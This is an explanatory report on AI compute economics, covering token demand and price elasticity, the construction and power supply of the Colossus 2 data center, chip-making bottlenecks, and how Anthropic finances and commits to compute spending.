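Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Rogelberg (2026) applies the idea to corporate budgets in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*.

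Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that, each year in 2024 and 2025, spending on AI compute in the United States grew at least 2.4-fold, computing capacity tripled, and quality-adjusted AI output grew more than 21-fold. Dividing 21 by 2.4 implies that the price of a unit of output fell almost ninefold a year, and the elasticity comes to 1.4.

The elasticity of 1.4 is weaker evidence than it looks. Korinek and McKelvey calculated output from computing capacity, falling prices and estimates of algorithmic progress rather than counting what people did with AI, so assuming a faster fall in price automatically produces more output. The growth in spending doesn't depend on those adjustments, but some of it would have happened at constant prices, because AI could do new things and more people had heard of it. The elasticity includes that growth, so the response to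 price alone is probably lower.

For forecasting chip sales, the combined effect matters more than the pure elasticity, and so far the combined effect has been strongly positive. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget and seven times its 2024 budget. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

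### Demand for tokens and the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the number of tokens people want with the number that chips could produce. It estimated supply as if all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

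The number of tokens the chips can write per second depends heavily on how much text the model has to take into account. For every token it writes, it has to read stored data about all the earlier ones from memory. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, which is realistic for a coding agent working on a large program, they could write only 500 million. The gap would be wider without a technique that DeepSeek developed for an earlier model and reused in V3. The technique compresses the stored data about earlier tokens, which takes more arithmetic but far less memory traffic.

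Demand is harder to estimate. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI started with the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47 percent of whom use AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as employees at Meta or some engineers at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could supply that many tokens for short requests but perhaps not for the longest ones.

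Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, so the ratio of demand to supply was almost tripling annually. At that pace, a fivefold surplus disappears in 18 months. By November 2026, Epoch AI had found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than expected but still less than half as fast as demand. Rising chip rental prices during 2026 also suggest that demand was outpacing supply.

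These growth rates can't simply be combined with Roodman's, because tokens differ in price and in the computation they need. A tenfold increase in tokens and a 13-fold fall in price would mean that spending fell by 23 percent, but it rose steeply. Roodman's price is for unchanged performance, and many customers move to better models as they appear, which cost more per token than last year's performance does today. Epoch AI also warns that it doesn't know whether small or large models account for most of the growth in tokens. If most of it comes from small models writing search summaries, tenfold growth in tokens requires much less than ten times the hardware.

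### When cheaper AI would reduce hardware demand

For inference, spending on hardware depends on how much AI people use, how much computation each task takes and how much computation a dollar buys:

growth in hardware spending = growth in use × change in compute per task ÷ growth in price-performance

Use here means the number of tasks of a given difficulty and quality. Suppose that each year algorithmic progress cuts the compute per task to a third and chips provide 1.49 times as much computation per dollar. Hardware spending then falls if use grows less than 4.5-fold a year. If the whole 13-fold fall in price came from better methods and chips, use would have to grow 13-fold to keep hardware spending constant. To the extent that prices fall because AI companies accept lower margins, each task needs as much hardware as before, so any increase in use adds to hardware demand.

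Use of AI could grow too slowly to offset its falling cost if AI became good enough for most of what people want from it. A company needs to sort each invoice only once, even if sorting becomes cheaper. So far, new uses that take far more computation per task, such as coding agents, have replaced the ones that ran into such limits.

Demand for training chips depends instead on whether a better model brings in more than it costs. If it does, a developer that can match last year's model with a third of the compute has reason to spend the savings on a better one. Better methods also raise the return on each chip. Chip purchases for training would fall if the next improvement weren't worth its cost, or if competitors could copy it so quickly that the developer never recovered the money. Methods like DeepSeek's make copying easier, so they could eventually discourage spending on frontier models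 even though they make each chip more productive.

Some buyers showed signs of limiting their spending on AI in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported data on what American firms pay for AI from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The average price fell 41 percent, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, so firms would have had to use 69 percent more tokens to spend as much as before. Leading models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent in about a month, and the firms that spend the most cut their spending per employee in August. If cuts like these continued across the market, the elasticity would be below 1, and the investors of January 2025 would have been right, though too early. But the rent for an H100 rose 22 percent between early August and early September, so demand from other customers was more than offsetting the cuts.

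## Colossus 2 and the physical limits on building data centers

Rising demand for AI leads to more computing only if companies can make the chips, house them and supply them with electricity. The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in 2026. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the data center's capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), enough to power a city the size of San Diego.

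A 90-day training run using the whole site at 40 percent utilization would take about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software, but the largest known training runs still used much less compute than the largest site could provide.

Epoch AI gets many of these figures by counting cooling equipment in satellite images. In September 2025 it saw 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 MW, and SpaceX later disclosed 210 MW for the first group of chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a lower usual accuracy, with about 80 percent of power estimates falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

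### From cleared land to a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the construction through images and company filings. The table adds the November figures.

| Date | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing hardware | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Crews begin clearing land | 0 | 0 | |
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s added | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
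| June 2026 | 220,000 more GB300s | 1.11 million | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| November 2026 | | 1.475 million | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion, at the same cost per megawatt |
| February 2027 (forecast) | Third building complete | 1.82 million | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt, including cooling, by mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after clearing began. Epoch AI says a site of that size usually takes about two years. SpaceXAI had a head start because one building was already standing.

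The company has built even faster on a smaller scale. It put up Colossus 1, also in Memphis, in 122 days, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025). Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that a newer building at Colossus 2 took about five months and expect the next to take four. Builders must still install and connect the equipment after the roof is complete, and Epoch AI allows 150 days for this unless images show otherwise.

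### The record for one site

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
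| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| January 2028 (forecast) | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 |

If Hyperion is the largest site in January 2028, growth will have slowed to a doubling about every ten months. On the old trend, the largest site would have 5.3 million H100-equivalents by then. But Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, and a company that can build in 16 months may not have started the site that will be largest. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Colossus 2 to add about 2 GW in just under a year. At the site's current ratio of computing to power, that would add 2.4 million H100-equivalents, enough to pass Hyperion.

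Hyperion's forecast also relies on better chips. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have 2.5 times the computing capacity of today's Colossus 2 with only 31 percent more power for its hardware.

### What a gigawatt costs

Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because they count different parts of a data center's power. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had at least 830 MW of power for its AI servers and 946 MW for all its computing hardware. With Epoch AI's default allowance for cooling and other overhead, the whole facility could draw about 1,320 MW. Dividing the $35.8 billion cost by these three figures gives $43 billion, $38 billion and $27 billion per gigawatt.

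Epoch AI estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The chip count at Colossus 2 allows a rough split of that $30 billion. The first 110,000 chips came with 210 megawatts of server power, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server, so a gigawatt can power about 524,000 chips.

| Item | Cost per gigawatt of server power |
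|---|---|
| 524,000 AI chips at $42,000 each | $22 billion |
| Networking, at 15 to 20 percent of the hardware | about $5 billion |
| Other server parts | about $3 billion |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment, construction labor and land | $14 billion |
| Total | $44 billion |

The $42,000 price is for a GB300, and the third row is what remains of the $30 billion. A site that generates its own electricity also needs a power plant, which costs $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion per gigawatt.

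Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the most expensive part of a data center, has given a higher total of up to $50 billion, according to a sponsored article in The Information. In an early 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel also estimated roughly $50 billion for a site with Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing gave a far lower cost for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, $2.7 million per megawatt. That is $2.7 billion per gigawatt, or $1.2 billion for 430 MW. The 220,000 chips in those clusters would have cost about $9 billion at $42,000 each, so the figure can't include them. It may cover the building and its equipment, which Epoch AI estimates typically cost $14 billion per gigawatt. If it covers all of those costs, SpaceX built very cheaply, and Epoch AI's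 estimate of $35.8 billion for the site in June could be as much as $9 billion too high. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 also works out to $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, which suggests that both estimates use a standard cost rather than SpaceX's actual spending.

### Purchase price and yearly rent

Patel puts the yearly rent for a gigawatt at about $10 billion, and the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, puts it at $10 billion to $13 billion. At those rates, a $50 billion purchase price equals about four to five years of rent.

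The rent has to cover the yearly cost of ownership, which Epoch AI estimates at $8.5 billion for a gigawatt of computing hardware. Most of this is the amortized cost of the equipment, plus a return for investors. Epoch AI charges 24 percent of the price of servers and networks each year and 13 percent of the price of buildings. Taking $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for hardware and $12 billion for the rest, gives

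0.24 × $26 billion + 0.13 × $12 billion = $7.8 billion

Electricity is a small part of the total by either of two estimates. Epoch AI puts it at about $0.6 billion a year, assuming that the hardware draws 71 percent of its maximum on average, that cooling and other overhead add 14 percent, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon puts it at $1.3 billion a year, the cost of running a full gigawatt continuously at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

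How long the chips last matters much more. If servers last three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, the top of the interviewer's range for rent. If they last seven, it falls to $7 billion.

These rents reflect large, long contracts. A rent of $10 billion a year for 524,000 chips comes to $2.18 an hour per chip, while short-term customers paid $6.75 an hour for a B200 in September 2026. At the short-term price, the same number of chips rented around the clock would bring in $31 billion a year. Few owners can charge that price for most of their chips, because they committed those chips years ahead.

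### The slowest link in making chips

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors for nearly all AI chips by printing patterns on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC then joins to the processor in one package, usually with a process called CoWoS. The finest patterns in both the processor and the memory require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

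Patel estimates that for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, TSMC has to supply about 55,000 wafers made with its 3-nanometer process and 6,000 made with an older one. The memory companies have to supply another 170,000. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes.

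A machine that processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year. Enough chips for a gigawatt of data centers each year therefore require about three and a half of these machines. Together the machines cost around $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the data center, and they can later help make chips for more data centers.

Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026, enough to make chips for 70 to 85 GW a year if they made only AI chips. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026, so lithography isn't the main limit yet. Patel expects it to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, because ASML makes only about 70 machines a year and can reach little more than 100 a year by 2030. Production is hard to expand because ASML's suppliers are highly specialized and the mirrors in each machine have to be almost perfect.

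Epoch AI names packaging, memory and advanced logic wafers as the three main bottlenecks in chip production in 2025, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) perhaps the tightest at the end of the year. The evidence for packaging is weaker, because Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers did not use all of the 2025 packaging capacity, although other companies may have used the rest. Patel describes packaging as an earlier bottleneck that was easier to clear, since it is much simpler than making the chips.

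Chip designers can't avoid the memory shortage by switching to ordinary memory, because the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. A chip connects to its memory along its edges, where space is limited. One stack of the latest HBM transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second along 11 to 13 millimeters of edge. Ordinary memory transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space, a twentieth or less.

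HBM also needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces several for phones and computers. Some of the extra supply for AI has come from this displacement. Patel says memory prices have tripled, and he expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to about 800 million in 2026 as makers of cheap phones cut production.

New factories will take longer. Memory companies lost money in 2023 and built almost no factories for several years. Because a factory takes about two years to build, Patel doesn't expect much new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. He considers factory space the main limit for 2026 and 2027. TSMC was also short of capacity. Patel says that when Google asked for more chips, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more for 2026, because Nvidia had placed firm orders earlier.

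Memory and advanced logic are therefore the most likely limits on chip output in late 2026. High chip rental prices that year are consistent with a continuing shortage, but they don't show which component is scarce.

### Why power use grows with spending

Chips become more efficient every year, yet a dollar spent on them still buys hardware that draws about as much electricity as before. The reason is that two trends cancel out:

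watts per dollar = computation per dollar ÷ computation per watt

Epoch AI finds that leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, and that computation per dollar has improved at roughly the same rate. If computation per dollar instead improves by 49 percent a year, the more recent figure, the power needed per dollar of chips would rise by about 6 percent a year. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice as much power, or slightly more.

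### Is electricity the real limit?

The local grid couldn't supply enough power for Colossus 2 in time, so SpaceXAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 the plant had 69 temporary turbines with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The company is also installing batteries that can hold 5.9 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the computing hardware at full load for almost five hours.

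A large grid connection came much later. On November 29, Musk announced a 500-kilovolt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company for the region, and said it would provide almost a gigawatt. The next day, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the connection was official. The TVA has not confirmed the amount of power, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). In August, its board had approved a request for more than 100 MW.

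Gaffney calls power the constraint on the whole industry, and Rasgon calls it a key bottleneck. Turbine makers have long waiting lists, and Musk has said that lead times for one kind of turbine blade run past 2030. Even SpaceX, which builds faster than anyone, has secured less power (over 8 GW) than the data centers it is bringing online will need (over 9 GW), by Knuhtsen and colleagues' count. Outside the United States and China, the grid can be too small. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW would take half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's.

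Patel disagrees that a shortage of power will stop American companies from building data centers. Only three manufacturers make the most efficient gas plants, but he counts 16 companies that sell some kind of gas-powered generating equipment, including converted aircraft engines and ship engines. Fuel cells and solar panels with batteries are other options. He also argues that batteries could free about a fifth of US grid capacity, which now sits idle except at peak times, though he concedes that the regulation would be difficult. He worries more about skilled labor. The OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 construction workers to build 1.2 GW of capacity.

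These alternatives add little to the cost of a data center. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Inefficient generators might cost $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500, which would add $2 billion to the $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Gaffney cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that a data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the site would recover the extra $2 billion by opening about two and a half months earlier.

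The two sides are partly talking about different things. Electricity shortages depend on the place and the date, and waiting for power can delay a site by years. But a company willing to pay more can usually shorten that wait, whereas no amount of money would produce a new memory factory within a few months. Judging by Colossus 2, chips are the harder limit to overcome in the United States, as long as officials allow on-site power plants.

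### Permits and voters

SpaceXAI installed its turbines quickly because Mississippi let portable equipment run for up to a year without air permits. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over what it called an unpermitted power plant. In June the US Department of Justice moved to intervene on the company's side and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Decoder reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had found xAI running turbines in violation of federal law. It also reports that SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business.

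Mississippi has since upheld a permit for 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW. The computing hardware can draw slightly more than that at full load, before counting cooling, so the site still depends on the temporary turbines or a large supply from the TVA. Neighbors in Southaven describe a constant drone like an aircraft taking off. SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

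Opposition has spread well beyond Memphis. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

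The votes probably overstate national opposition, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already angry. Developers can also go elsewhere. Patel thinks SpaceX would have had an easier time in Texas, where it could have avoided much of the permitting. Moving a project takes time, though. Generating power on site is the quickest way around a slow grid connection, but the noise and exhaust give residents of the next town more reason to object.

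## Anthropic: how an AI developer finances its computing

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the funding and found that investors had committed $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centers by August 2026. In each deal, another company borrowed the money against Anthropic's promise to rent the equipment for years.

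### A separate company to own the chips

The chips are TPUs, which Google developed with the chip company Broadcom, and they need more than a gigawatt of power. The financing works like this:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages.
3. AI XPV buys the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, and leases them to Anthropic.
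4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold. If a sale doesn't raise enough to repay the investors it protects, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported $29 billion.

The investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

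Leasing spreads the cost over time, but the annual payments are still large. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6 percent interest takes about $8.2 billion a year, nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue when it announced the program. Investors were therefore relying on revenue growth, and many committed money before that growth came. Annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026.

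### What the interest rates show

The debt has three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Protected by Broadcom | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 investors would receive the $20 billion, Broadcom would pay them another $10 billion, and the B investors would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B investors would get back $2 billion.

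B pays 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2. Broadcom's promise supports A2, but A2 investors are also repaid first and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as an upper limit on what the promise is worth to them. On $24 billion of debt, 2.75 points come to $660 million a year, so Broadcom's support saves at most that much interest on A2.

Some investors were willing to lend against Anthropic's payments and the racks without a guarantee, and the 8.5 percent rate suggests they didn't think default was likely. If they expected to lose everything in a default and wanted the extra 2.75 points only to cover that loss, they put the risk of default at about 2.75 percent a year, or 13 percent over five years. If they expected to recover half, the same 2.75 points would imply twice the yearly risk.

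But B is only 13 percent of the debt, so its rate doesn't show whether lenders would have provided the other $30 billion without Broadcom, or what rate they would have charged.

### Google's support for the data centers

The data-center loans are structured similarly, with Google in Broadcom's role. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware. Fluidstack, a data-center company, rents the sites from them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

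TeraWulf, the developer of Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, raised $3.2 billion for the project and has to finish the buildings. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent on each building when it is delivered. Google can pay any rent Fluidstack misses and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

This debt pays 7.75 percent interest even with Google's support. Epoch AI suggests that investors want a higher rate because construction may be delayed and because Google's support is limited and takes effect only once a lease begins.

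### The accounts of November 2026

Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter results on November 2 in an amended filing for its stock market listing. The table combines figures from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
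|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure spending | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but compute spending grew faster than revenue during the third quarter. Each dollar of compute brought in $1.72 of revenue, down from $2.06 in the second quarter. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models also reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million.

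In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. If it had cost half as much, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion that quarter.

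The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of how the business performed. Nearly $22 billion of it came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, mostly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

Anthropic also has a lot of cash. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Including an available credit line, its liquidity was $146.6 billion at the end of September.

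### $900 billion of promises

The filing listed $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

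Google's cloud business accounts for about $121 billion. Anthropic also agreed to deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. It owes another $125.2 billion, before interest, under five-year leases for Anthropic Direct. Through this program, Anthropic leases dedicated hardware and data centers instead of buying all its computing through cloud companies. It expects this capacity to replace some of the expensive short-term compute.

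Some of the $900.9 billion is less firm than the rest. In the November 2 version, about $213.8 billion belonged to arrangements that Anthropic could still terminate or that depended on conditions such as a partner obtaining financing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). One contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could therefore leave if demand falls, or SpaceX could if another customer offers more.

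Other contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if the chips sit idle. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed dollar amount.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it owes. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in June customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes in the next twelve months alone. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

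### Ordering before demand is known

Anthropic has to reserve computing capacity years ahead because chips and buildings take so long to produce. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that if Anthropic orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, revenue may not cover the bills. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

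A simple calculation shows how cautious that is. Suppose that every dollar of capacity in use brings in $1.72, as in the third quarter, and ignore all other costs. An idle dollar of capacity then loses $1, while a missing one loses 72 cents of profit. To maximize its average profit, a company would add capacity until

0.72 × chance that the next unit is needed = 1 × chance that it sits idle

The two sides are equal when the next unit has a 58 percent chance of being needed, so the company would order enough to meet the 42nd percentile of demand, which is much more than it would order for the 10th.

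The calculation assumes that the tenth idle billion hurts no more than the first. In reality a large enough surplus bankrupts the company and ends all its future profits, so it makes sense to order less. (The calculation also treats all compute as serving customers, although Anthropic uses much of it for research.)

A company that orders compute for the 10th percentile of forecast demand should expect to run short most of the time. It then has to turn customers away or pay high prices for capacity at short notice. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute looks like the result of ordering too little, though a deliberate decision to do more research would have led to the same spending.

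### How much growth the commitments require

Whether $900.9 billion is reckless depends on how fast revenue grows. If compute takes a constant share of revenue, then

revenue needed = commitments ÷ share of revenue spent on compute

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $67.8 billion a year. Without any growth, the $70.7 billion due in the next twelve months would exceed its entire revenue. To keep compute at 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic needs $70.7 billion ÷ 0.58, or $122 billion, over those four quarters. Starting from $17.0 billion, quarterly revenue has to grow by a factor g each quarter such that

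17.0 × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴) = 122

which gives g = 1.25, or growth of 25 percent a quarter. The same method covers the seventeen quarters to the end of 2030, when commitments total $451.6 billion.

| Share of revenue spent on compute | Growth needed per quarter, next 12 months | Growth needed per quarter, to end of 2030 | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 5% | 21% |
| 58% | 25% | 10% | 48% |
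| 40% | 42% | 14% | 68% |

In the first row, Anthropic could only just pay its compute bill, with nothing left for staff or anything else. In the second, its revenue would reach about $360 billion a year by late 2030.

Anthropic needs to grow faster over the next twelve months than in the years after. The 25 percent a quarter it needs is about half of its growth in the third quarter, but its growth rate had just fallen by two thirds. If the rate fell by two thirds again every quarter, revenue over the next four quarters would be about $82 billion, and the commitments would take up 86 percent of it. Anthropic could cover the shortfall from its cash for a while, but not through 2030, because revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year while its commitments average $106 billion a year.

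These figures will rise if Anthropic keeps signing contracts and fall if it cancels some of those it can. The company expects growth to slow, but it wrote of meeting the commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

### OpenAI's revenue and compute spending

OpenAI appears to spend much more on compute relative to its revenue than Anthropic does. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI found separately that the company had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $2 for every dollar of revenue at February's rate. Anthropic had a similar ratio in 2025, but its revenue has since outgrown its compute spending.

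| Company and period | Revenue | Compute | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.72 |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $0.57 |

The 2025 figures follow from the growth rates that Yicai reports. Over the year, Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold, while its compute spending grew only about fourfold.

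OpenAI would need about $88 billion of revenue in 2026 to match Anthropic's ratio for that year while spending $50 billion on compute. Its revenue has probably risen since February, but it would have had to grow extremely fast to approach that figure. OpenAI is therefore likely to depend more on investors than Anthropic does. Yicai also cites market reports that OpenAI had lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

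### The case that financing won't soon limit growth

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. Its main evidence is that investors were willing to commit this much to a program that began when Anthropic earned less than $9 billion a year, so they should commit more to a company earning several times as much. A record of payments on the first deals would also make later ones easier to judge. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the chip financing as the first transaction in a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers through 2028.

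A much larger deal followed within three months. On October 26, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the four financial firms agreed to fund another chip purchase for Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth."

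Some banks nearly withdrew from the deal, though, because they thought the returns were too low for the risk, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by 董 (2026) in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*. Tan kept them in by agreeing over a weekend to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. The deal is good evidence that the money exists, but also that lenders want better terms from Broadcom before they provide it.

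Broadcom can guarantee debt like this only so many times. Investors value its guarantee because they think it could pay, and each new one makes that less certain. Broadcom supports $30 billion of debt, on which it could lose up to $29 billion, for a little over a gigawatt of chips. Twenty gigawatts on the same terms would expose it to as much as $580 billion, less whatever customers had already repaid.

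### When suppliers back their own customers

Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, guarantor and lender. Under a separate agreement, it will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56 billion. Anthropic disclosed that the arrangement creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

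Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier's money or credit helps a customer buy the supplier's products. The sales are real, though the term can suggest otherwise. Outside investors provided most of the cash in the two chip deals, and Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in a quarter. But the same companies would lose money in several ways at once if demand for AI fell.

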